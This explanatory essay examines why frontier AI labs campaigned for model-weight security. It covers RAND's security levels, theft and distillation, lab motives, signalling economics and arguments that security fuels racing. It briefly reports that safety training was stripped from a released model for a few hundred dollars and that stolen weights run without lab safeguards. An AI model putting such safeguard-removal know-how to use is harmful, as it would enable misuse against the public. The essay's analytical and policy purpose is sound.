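# Why frontier AI labs campaigned for stronger AI security: the motives attributed to them and the evidence

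## What the labs asked for and how observers explain it

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the best current capability. Since 2023 several of them have urged governments, and each other, to guard advanced models against theft. They first called for better security on the labs' own computers, then for security rules across the industry, and by 2026 also for measures against foreign companies that copy American models. Observers disagree about the labs' motives. Some believe the labs' stated aim of preventing catastrophe. Others think the labs want to protect trade secrets, attract customers, follow the political mood in Washington or hinder competitors.

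### Weights, and how a lab can lose them

Most of the argument concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which fill terabytes of storage for a frontier model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need the data, the research or the training run, only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts connect), which the weights may reveal.

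A lab that runs a model on its own machines can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this once a thief is running a stolen copy. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests also gives little protection. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team before running the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

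Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to the file that stores it. A developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, that the technique has many legitimate uses. He objected to industrial-scale distillation that violates the provider's terms of service, which transfers the abilities without the safeguards. The copy is usually weaker than the original. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the United States but not level with it.

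Distillation and theft partly overlap. RAND counts distillation among its 38 ways to steal weights, and a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, describes how a thief could steal a large model and distill it into small, cheap ones.

Unlike theft, open release is the developer's choice. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose developers let anyone download, run and modify the weights, while users reach a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, and in July Meta deliberately published those of Llama 2. RAND left openly released models out of its study because there is no benefit in securing one copy of a public file. Open release still resembles theft in its potential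 for misuse, since strangers hold copies that the developer can neither monitor nor recall.

Labs also have secrets other than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the techniques and design know-how that make models better. This knowledge is in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

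RAND's report also provided the five-level scale people now use to discuss lab security. Each level corresponds to an attacker that a system at that level could probably stop, and adds measures to those required at lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
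| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers the top level of the scale, describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. A lab would therefore have to ask the state for something whether it sincerely wanted this protection or merely wanted closer ties with the state.

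The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, points out that labs do not publish their security level, and the estimates come from outsiders. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, with a few of Anthropic's controls closer to SL4. Anthropic's target at the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was similar. Its ASL-3 standard covered criminals, corporate spies, insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not a state that builds a new attack specifically against the company.

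### The record of advocacy

Security advocacy here means public calls by labs for stronger protection of weights and AI secrets, by themselves, by rivals or by law. The main steps were these:

- July 2023: Seven companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, made voluntary commitments at the White House. ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* reproduces the text, which includes a promise to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Anthropic had lobbied for the commitments as well as signing them, by its own account in Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The same week, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called on all labs to go far beyond normal commercial security, starting with a rule that no one person can reach critical systems alone. It suggested voluntary arrangements first, and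 government purchasing rules or regulation later.
- October 2023: Ahead of Britain's AI safety summit, OpenAI said that it was investing in the same safeguards and shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, as VentureBeat reported.
- May 2024: OpenAI proposed six security measures for AI infrastructure in *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. One was to extend encryption into the AI chips themselves, so that weights stay unreadable until they reach an approved processor.
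- March 2025: Both companies sent the US government suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic wanted channels for sharing threat intelligence between labs and spy agencies, and faster security clearances for lab staff. OpenAI's filing warned about the Chinese developer DeepSeek.
- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for binding law, including strong weight security at every company that develops advanced models. Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without parallel action on distillation, though he disclaimed any lobbying for particular policies.
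- July 2026: After the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American performance, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights and asked again for a crackdown on distillation.
- November 2026: Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its weight security, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei also proposed that the law block very capable models whose safety and security have not kept pace, as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported.

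### Three different requests

People often file all of this under "AI security", but the list mixes three requests with different winners and losers.

A lab may ask for help in protecting its own model weights. In 2023, for example, Anthropic suggested that the US government treat AI developers somewhat like critical infrastructure, with shared intelligence about attackers. The government bears part of the cost of such help, and competitors lose little. Labs' promises to protect their own weights fall into the same category and are now routine. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, from Anthropic to Nvidia, and lists weight security as a common element.

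Asking the government to make every lab protect its weights is a larger step. Amodei did so in his 2026 proposals, as did Anthropic earlier when it suggested writing security standards into government contracts. Such a rule also binds the company that proposes it, although a rich company with a large security team can comply more easily than a small one.

Another category of measures restricts what rivals build or release. It includes sanctions on companies that distil American models, and would include a ban on open weights. The labs do not agree on these restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed the July 2026 letter that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight AI, while Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

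A carelessly drafted security rule can restrict rivals. A law requiring every developer of advanced models to keep the weights from outsiders would ban open release unless it made an exception, whatever its sponsors intended. The White House commitments avoided this problem because they covered unreleased weights and, as summarized in Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), said that companies should release weights "only when intended". Meta could therefore sign them and continue publishing Llama.

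### Five explanations

Five accounts of the labs' motives recur in the debate.

- Fear of catastrophe: the labs think that criminals, terrorists or a hostile state could do enormous harm with a stolen model. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that the company cared much more about the spread of a dangerous technology than about its intellectual property.
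- Trade secrets: the weights are the product, and a company that loses them hands a competitor years of work. Ladish calls them "extremely valuable IP" and thinks that existing incentives might carry a company to SL3, perhaps even SL4, but not to SL5.
- Customers: governments and large firms give sensitive work to suppliers they trust, so a reputation for security, or a purchasing rule that demands it, can bring in contracts. Anthropic's 2023 proposal cited the precedent of software companies that invested heavily in federal security standards to keep their government business, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted the industry's turn to military work, though they flagged it as a source of harm and not as the reason for security advocacy.
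- China: on this account the labs talk about theft by China because officials in Washington already worry about it and will listen. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* records that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and the cyberspace ambassador Nathaniel Fick were warning of such theft around the time of the 2023 commitments.
- Burdening competitors: rules that treat weights as dangerous goods cost little to a company that keeps its weights private and a great deal to one that gives them away. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and competes with Anthropic, has accused it of "fear-based marketing" that justifies leaving AI in the hands of a few companies, as Noqta (2026) reports.

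These accounts can all be partly true. RAND makes a similar point about weight security in general, saying that companies always had a commercial reason to protect their models and that the growing danger to the public gave them another. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise counts lost intellectual property and the spread of models without safeguards as two harms of the same theft. Security that prevents the theft prevents both harms, so a lab's decision to adopt it is, on its own, little evidence of the lab's motive.

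A policy can benefit a company without that benefit being the company's reason for requesting it. In July 2026, Amodei wrote that barring American businesses from Chinese open-weight models would "protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". Evidence that a ban would reduce competition does not, by itself, refute his denial.

A speaker's financial interest or sincerity doesn't determine whether a claim is true. If an attacker can strip the safeguards from a stolen model for a few hundred dollars, that is still true when the person pointing it out owns shares in an AI company. In 2023 Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and other researchers at Stanford and Princeton, quoted by VentureBeat, judged the evidence that open models add to existing risks "quite limited". A lab employee could have sincerely feared those models and still overestimated the danger.

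People within the same company can also have different motives. Clinton said he spent almost half his working time protecting one file, and he described this as a proliferation issue. According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the commitments his employer signed describe unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", to be guarded like trade secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) deliberately combines conscience and competition, describing a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits and competitors copy those practices to avoid losing staff. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November 2026. A founder may have feared misuse of AI before the company had a model worth stealing, while a security engineer wants the budget to do the job properly and a lobbyist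 uses whichever argument persuades a particular official.

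## How a company's motive can be inferred from what it says and does

The people in a lab may not share one motive, so it is easier to ask whether the lab would have called for stronger security without a given motive. By this counterfactual test, the motive mattered if the lab would otherwise have kept quiet, spoken later or asked for something else.

Suppose a lab's managers stopped believing that a stolen model could kill people, but the weights were still as valuable and U.S. officials still as worried about China. If the managers would still send Congress the same proposal, their fear of those deaths made no difference to it, even if the fear was sincere.

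The test gives an odd result when either of two motives, such as fear and the wish to protect secrets, would have been enough on its own. The lab would keep calling for security if either one were removed, which seems to imply that neither mattered. Looking at the details of a request mostly avoids this problem. Both motives could lead a lab to ask for help against hackers, but a lab that only wants to protect its own secrets has little reason to ask that competitors protect theirs.

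A company's motives can't be tested by rerunning history, so comparisons between companies have to serve instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both own valuable secret weights, but OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter on open-weight AI and Anthropic did not. Owning secret weights therefore can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show what does, because the two companies also differ in their products, investors and politics.

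### Weighing a piece of evidence

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. To update a belief, an observer multiplies the odds by this ratio. If an observer thinks a lab is as likely to have acted partly out of fear as purely out of self-interest, the odds start at 1 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 6 in favor of fear raises them to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

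The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe any real lab.

| Evidence | Probability if fear mattered | Probability if only self-interest did | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief in fear becomes | A 20% belief in fear becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab publicly calls for security | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 1.1 | 53% | 22% |
| The lab accepts a costly delay for security | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% | 60% |
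| The lab never accepts such a delay | 0.7 | 0.95 | about 0.7 | 42% | 16% |

A frightened lab would be expected to call publicly for stronger security, but a selfish lab is nearly as likely to, which makes the call weak evidence of either motive. Most frightened labs in this example never accept a costly delay, but selfish labs accept one even less often, so a delay is strong evidence that a lab is frightened.

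Ten independent public calls would multiply the odds by about 3.2, but ten statements from the same press office would multiply them by less because they are not independent. Once the office has settled on a message, it is likely to repeat it whichever explanation is true.

The ratios also depend on guesses about how selfish companies behave. An observer who thinks a delay makes good publicity might put the probability that a selfish company would delay at 0.15 instead of 0.05, which would lower the ratio from 6 to 2. Much of the disagreement about the labs' motives is over estimates like this one.

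### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, but such a statement can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her ability when the employer does not. If an able applicant would be bored in the easy job and a less able one would struggle in the hard job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the hard job in either case, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability whatever the truth is, so her claim carries no information.

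Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a speaker who shares some but not all of the listener's interests reveals only the range in which the truth lies. They also showed that talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are more alike.

In an invented example, a lab knows how serious the threat of theft is on a scale from 0 to 100. An official considers every value equally likely and wants a response that matches the threat, while the lab always wants one that is 10 points stronger. The official can't trust exact figures, because the lab would add 10 to each. But the official can trust the lab to say whether the threat is "low" (under 30) or "high" (30 or more). The official responds to "low" with 15 and to "high" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true threat is 30, the lab wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from either,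 so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. Below 30 it prefers the response to "low" and above 30 the response to "high", so it tells the truth. If the lab wanted 25 or more extra points, the official couldn't trust even these two words.

Governments and labs both lose when a thief takes a dangerous model, so a lab's warnings about attackers can be informative, even if somewhat exaggerated. Its statements about its own motives are weaker evidence, because a lab that only wants to protect its revenue would also like people to believe it fears catastrophe. Jason Clinton's remark that proliferation mattered more to Anthropic than intellectual property may have been accurate, but an insincere executive would have had reason to say the same.

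Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that AI companies' declarations of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because to do so they must be reliably connected to ethical behaviour. This may be slightly too strict, since Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. A plain statement of motive should therefore count as weak evidence for that motive, with a likelihood ratio a little above 1.

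### When a cost is informative

A costly signal is an act that lets observers learn about an actor's motive, because an actor without that motive would not find the act worthwhile. The idea comes from Spence (1973). *Job Market Signaling* describes a hypothetical employer choosing among workers worth 1 and workers worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education each has. The less productive workers need twice as much effort and money to get the same education.

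Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Those units cost a less productive worker 1.5, leaving 0.5 of the higher wage, so this worker is better off taking the wage of 1. They cost a more productive worker only 0.75, leaving 1.25, so this worker gets the education. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, although education has made nobody more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also separate them. If education cost everyone the same, all the workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

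The amount a lab spends on security is therefore not enough to infer its motive. A month's delay costs a lab the same revenue whether or not it fears a disaster, but a lab that does also values the reduced risk. Delay is evidence of concern because a worried lab has more reason to accept it. An expensive security programme that pays for itself through defence contracts attracts both kinds of lab, so adopting one is little evidence of either motive.

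CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in a 2023 brief and distinguished four kinds of cost. A lab could make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a published security policy; spend money up front, for example on an isolated data centre; commit itself to paying later, as with a schedule of outside audits; or make an investment that it can recover over time, such as a certificate that wins customers. The certificate is the weakest evidence of fear, because the lab expects to get its money back.

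In experiments, Quek (2020), *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found that all four kinds of costly signal can make a sender more credible when the costs are high, and that recoverable costs can do so even when they are low. These experiments measured what observers believe, and labs can exploit those beliefs. Rosenstock points out that companies can game signals by learning which ones are rewarded and sending them without the behaviour that once went with them. She also notes that expensive signals may be incompatible with commercial success. A lab that fears catastrophe may choose not to delay because it expects a less careful competitor to overtake it.

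A penalty must also be foreseeable to show how much a company was willing to accept when it took a position. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon may be an example of one that wasn't. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government turned to powers designed for foreign adversaries. It had publicly used one of them only once, in 2025, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, so an American company could hardly have planned for such a penalty.

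If a company keeps to its position after learning what the penalty will be, that is evidence of its motive. Observers can't infer a motive from its going to court to have the penalty lifted, since almost any company would do that. They also have to consider that a company that has spent years advertising its principles may keep to them because dropping them would be embarrassing.

### How much security self-interest would buy

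To recognise unselfish spending, one needs an estimate of what a selfish company would spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, provide the standard model. A company holds information that an attacker would manage to steal with probability v if the company spent nothing extra on security. The loss from a theft is L, and the company can spend an amount z to make theft less likely. In one simple version of the model, the probability falls to

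v / (az + 1)

where a measures how effective each unit of spending is. Strictly, L is the loss multiplied by the probability that someone attacks at all. The example below treats an attack as certain.

The company wants to minimise its spending plus its remaining expected loss, z + vL/(az + 1). It should keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. That dollar prevents vaL/(az + 1)², and setting this equal to 1 gives the best amount:

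z = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

Suppose a hypothetical lab has v = 0.2 and a = 0.01 per million dollars. If a theft would cost the lab itself $20 billion, vaL is 40 and the best amount to spend is about $532 million, which cuts the probability of theft from 20% to about 3.2%. If society's total loss, including the lab's, is $200 billion, vaL is 400 and the best amount to spend is $1.9 billion, which cuts the probability to 1%.

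The lab would not spend the larger sum out of self-interest alone. Raising its spending from $532 million to $1,900 million would cost it another $1,368 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $432 million, leaving it $935 million worse off. Society's expected loss would fall by $4.3 billion. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes the general problem that companies may rationally invest too little because some of the harm from a breach falls on others.

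Commercial interest alone therefore can't explain spending far above the private optimum, and in this example it costs $935 million to signal another motive. The law leaves Anthropic room for such spending. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people it affects.

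A lab also acts against its commercial interest when it asks for a law that would require it to spend $1.9 billion, unless the law would raise its rivals' costs by more than its own.

Gordon and Loeb also tried a formula in which the most vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. A company should then spend nothing on protecting it, because affordable measures would barely reduce the danger. A selfish lab could therefore invest heavily against criminals and give up on stopping the most capable states. This agrees with Ladish's guess that existing incentives would not lead a lab to reach SL5.

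The model is more useful as a guide to reasoning than as a measuring tool. Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses, so applying it to the $200 billion case goes beyond its purpose. They assume a company cares only about average outcomes, but one that feared bankruptcy would spend more than $532 million for entirely selfish reasons. They also assume that spending comes in small steps, although an isolated network is one large purchase. Finally, they assume the company can't influence how often attackers try, but a state that badly wants an AI model will try harder when the first attempt fails.

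Outsiders don't know the inputs either. If security spending were a tenth as effective as assumed here, the private optimum would nearly double, to $1 billion. If the lab's own loss were $200 billion instead of $20 billion, self-interest would justify the full $1.9 billion. A loss that size is conceivable for a large lab. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The model also counts only the losses that security prevents. Contracts won through a reputation for security are a private benefit too, and an observer has to include them before calling any spending unselfish.

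### Which sources are hard to fake

The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end is verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but can't lie. The sources on the labs' motives fall at different points between the two, listed here from easiest to hardest to fake:

1. Press statements. The company chooses the words and the moment, and exaggeration costs it little.
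2. Lobbying disclosures. American law requires lobbyists to report the issues they worked on and the money involved. A company can't easily hide that it lobbied on a bill, but the form doesn't require it to state which changes it wanted.
3. S-1 filings. Investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements in its prospectus.
4. Leaked messages. The author was writing to colleagues and had less reason to impress the public. However, outsiders may be unable to confirm that a message is genuine, and the person who leaked it chose what to leave out.
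5. Court records. Opposing lawyers can make a company hand over internal messages and can question its executives under oath. This yields the same kind of material as a leak, with better proof that it is genuine. The arguments that a company's own lawyers file belong much nearer to press statements.

Statements in an S-1 vary widely in their value as evidence, and claims about past events carry weight because a court can check them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes one such claim, that Anthropic postponed a training run to guard against weight theft. A court would find it harder to check whether that was the only reason for the delay.

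Warnings about the future are weaker evidence of motive. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. In the filing, the company concedes that its safeguards against misuse are incomplete. Such passages are partly defensive, because investors who have read about a danger will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of, including catastrophes that the managers may not worry about.

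A company also uses its prospectus to sell shares. Mowshowitz, a commentator who read the filing closely, found much of it boilerplate and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If that is right, the company's fears are greater than the filing suggests, though its speeches to safety-minded audiences may exaggerate them. A claim that a lab makes to both investors and safety researchers therefore deserves more trust than one it makes to a single audience.

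### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out how a lab would behave if one motive alone drove its advocacy.

| | Fear of catastrophe | Trade secrets | Customers | China | Burdening competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | Anyone who could misuse a model, including terrorists and insiders | Competitors, industrial spies, departing staff | Whoever worries the customer | China, even where others pose the same threat | Any user of a freely available model |
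| Rivals' security | Wants it raised everywhere | Indifferent | Prefers to be ahead | Wants it raised at American companies | Wants requirements that rivals struggle to meet |
| Sharing of methods | Shares with all labs | Shares only what helps to catch thieves | Shares enough to impress buyers | Shares with US agencies and allies | Shares little, since help lowers rivals' costs |
| Binding rules | Supports them, even for itself | Prefers tougher penalties for theft | Supports standards that it already meets | Supports sanctions and export controls | Supports rules that weigh most on others |
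| Exemptions | For models too weak to be dangerous | For its own internal practices | For suppliers that already hold a certificate | For American and allied companies | For its own way of releasing models |
| Timing | Follows gains in dangerous capabilities | Follows thefts and the rising value of its models | Comes before major contracts | Follows the mood in Washington | Follows competitors' successes |
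| When security costs money | Pays more than its own losses justify | Pays up to its private optimum | Pays if contracts cover the cost | Talks more than it spends | Pays if rivals lose more |

The row on exemptions is especially useful for telling the motives apart, because a lab has to decide whom a rule should spare, and each motive suggests a different answer. The row on which attackers a lab names is less useful, because the lab can change them without giving anything up.

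The timing of a lab's statement is often ambiguous evidence of its motive, because several possible causes arrive together. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was a more capable model, a Chinese one and an open-weight competitor, and a lab that called for action that month could have been responding to any of these. An equally capable open-weight model from an American company would be a better test. A lab worried about catastrophe or competition should object to it about as strongly, while a lab that was following the US government's hostility to China should object much less.

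## Fear of catastrophe

The labs say they want stronger security because a stolen model could contribute to a disaster. Anthropic has written the most about such disasters, especially in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei published the essay on 26 January 2026, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026). It barely discusses theft, but it contains most of the premises of the argument about theft.

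### From theft to catastrophe

One premise is that advanced models can help amateurs make weapons. Models learn virology and genetic engineering from the scientific papers and books they are trained on. Anthropic argues in an explanation of its work on biological risk that this makes such knowledge easier to acquire.

Amodei adds that few people have so far had both the ability and the wish to start a pandemic, because trained virologists usually have careers to lose and violent loners usually lack the skill. A model that could guide a loner through months of laboratory work would supply that skill. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

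Amodei thinks the best objection is that most violent people would never attempt such a project, which takes patience and could infect the attacker. He considers this poor protection, because one attempt could kill millions and some groups have already tried. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. On cyberattacks, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real risks to banks and critical infrastructure.

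Another premise is that someone who steals a model can run it without the lab's safeguards. Since mid-2025, Anthropic's safeguards have included classifiers, programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. For some models, the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. The loss is also permanent, because the thief can sell or publish copies of the model, and arresting the thief later won't recover them all.

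The last part of the argument is that theft would leave less time for safety work. Amodei wants democracies to be a few years ahead of authoritarian states, so that they can use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. Suppose a lab is nine months ahead of a foreign rival and plans to use six of those months for safety work. If the rival steals the model, the lead is gone, and the lab has to cut the work short or risk falling behind. The rival can also use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

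Any thief who can rent enough hardware, including a criminal gang, can misuse a stolen model. To exploit the lab's lost lead, a thief needs the chips and staff to develop the model further, so in practice it must be a state or a large company. A lab that worries mainly about terrorists without state backing could therefore accept SL3 on RAND's scale, but one that worries about losing its lead to a major power needs SL5.

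### Amodei's two nightmare scenarios

In the July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei described two "nightmare scenarios". The one he fears more is that an authoritarian government builds stronger models than the United States has and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers China the most capable such government but not the only one. The other scenario is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or biological attack, or that the model has serious alignment problems, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

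Amodei wrote that he had held these positions for many years. This is consistent with his January essay, where he argued that people should probably worry substantially more about AI being used to seize power than about attacks by individuals and small groups.

A terrorist with a stolen model is already an example of the lesser fear, but a government that steals a model only catches up and has to improve on it to get ahead. Theft should still worry Amodei more than distillation does, since he thinks distillation leaves China a few months behind. Yet the three measures he asked for in July were chip export controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety testing, and did not include protecting model weights.

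He was replying to a dispute about open-weight models, which may explain the omission. But his January essay, which proposed defences against rogue AI, bioweapons and AI-enabled dictatorship, did not propose protecting weights from theft either. In testimony for Anthropic to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

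Anthropic's fear of authoritarian AI has therefore led it to ask for chip controls first and security for model weights second. This order is defensible because a government without chips can neither train its own frontier models nor run a stolen one at scale, and because a lab can start protecting its weights without waiting for Congress. But the order means that the strength of the fear doesn't by itself explain how much effort the company puts into advocating for security.

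### Evidence that people in the labs hold the belief

Some lab founders worried about the dangers of AI before they had products to sell. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Concrete Problems in AI Safety, a 2016 paper co-written by Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, describes how AI systems could cause accidents. Years later, in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic's founders had been concerned about unpredictable models and about nation-states using them. His recollection is weaker evidence than the earlier documents because he was running a leading lab by then.

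The early documents are about losing control of AI, and there was little to steal in 2016. So these documents can't show that the labs feared theft before they had commercial reasons to prevent it.

Staff have sometimes spoken up against their employers' wishes. The Hill described a 2024 letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about AI risk. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories probably believed their complaint, since making it put their jobs or their standing in the industry at risk.

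Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that this concern exists even "within our organization" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's reputation*, 2026). Nolan added that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The admission that insiders are concerned is more informative than the other warnings, because a lawyer who wanted only to guard against lawsuits could have listed the danger without it. However, the filing doesn't include how many people share the concern. Mowshowitz noted that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

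The broadest evidence is an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which employees of several competing labs published on 28 July 2026. The number of signatories depends on the date:

- 28 July: 1,134, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of that day's list, on which 267 people were anonymous.
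- 29 July: 1,224, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.
- 2 August: 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

Mowshowitz also quoted Andrew Trask's count from the evening of 28 July, which used LinkedIn to estimate each company's staff size.

| Employer | Signatories | Estimated staff | Share |
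|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Another 62 signatories on the saved list worked at Meta. In 2023, when Time reported on a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, no Meta employee had signed it. The change could reflect new staff as well as employees who changed their minds.

The signatories warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress. They did not ask for a slowdown now, a point Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They mentioned security only once, saying that society may need time to "develop security measures".

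The letter is therefore evidence that people in the labs were afraid, but hardly evidence that they feared theft. Signing it also carried little risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and the signatories asked for limits that would bind every company at once. Some of the comments are more revealing. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, for example, had no obvious commercial reason to write that he used to wish big training gains were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

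### The argument that security encourages racing

Some people who worry about catastrophe doubt that better security helps. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extreme worlds. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI (AI with general abilities at about a human level) could dominate the others. By this reasoning, each step toward perfect security would increase the incentive to win the race to AGI.

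An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Two countries race to build a powerful AI model. If the winner keeps it secret, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If the loser steals it, both get 40.

| | 80% chance of theft | 20% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's expected payoff | 52 | 88 |
| Loser's expected payoff | 32 | 8 |
| Advantage of winning | 20 | 80 |

Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse. If s is the chance of theft, the advantage of winning is 100 × (1 − s). The payoff after a theft doesn't affect this advantage, because both sides get it whoever won.

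*Hot Take* also raises a problem for its own argument that easy theft discourages investment. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, even though states could almost certainly steal frontier models. Investors may expect to earn their money back before a theft, or may be paying for customers and data centres that a thief can't copy. If so, better security would do less to speed up a race already under way.

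The post acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger if the main danger is misuse. A race between two governments may be dangerous, but easy theft would also give criminals and terrorists access to the model. The post's partial answer is that companies might decide not to build dangerous capabilities at all if theft were obviously easy. The labs' behaviour so far gives little support for this, since they kept building even though outsiders doubted that their security could stop a determined state.

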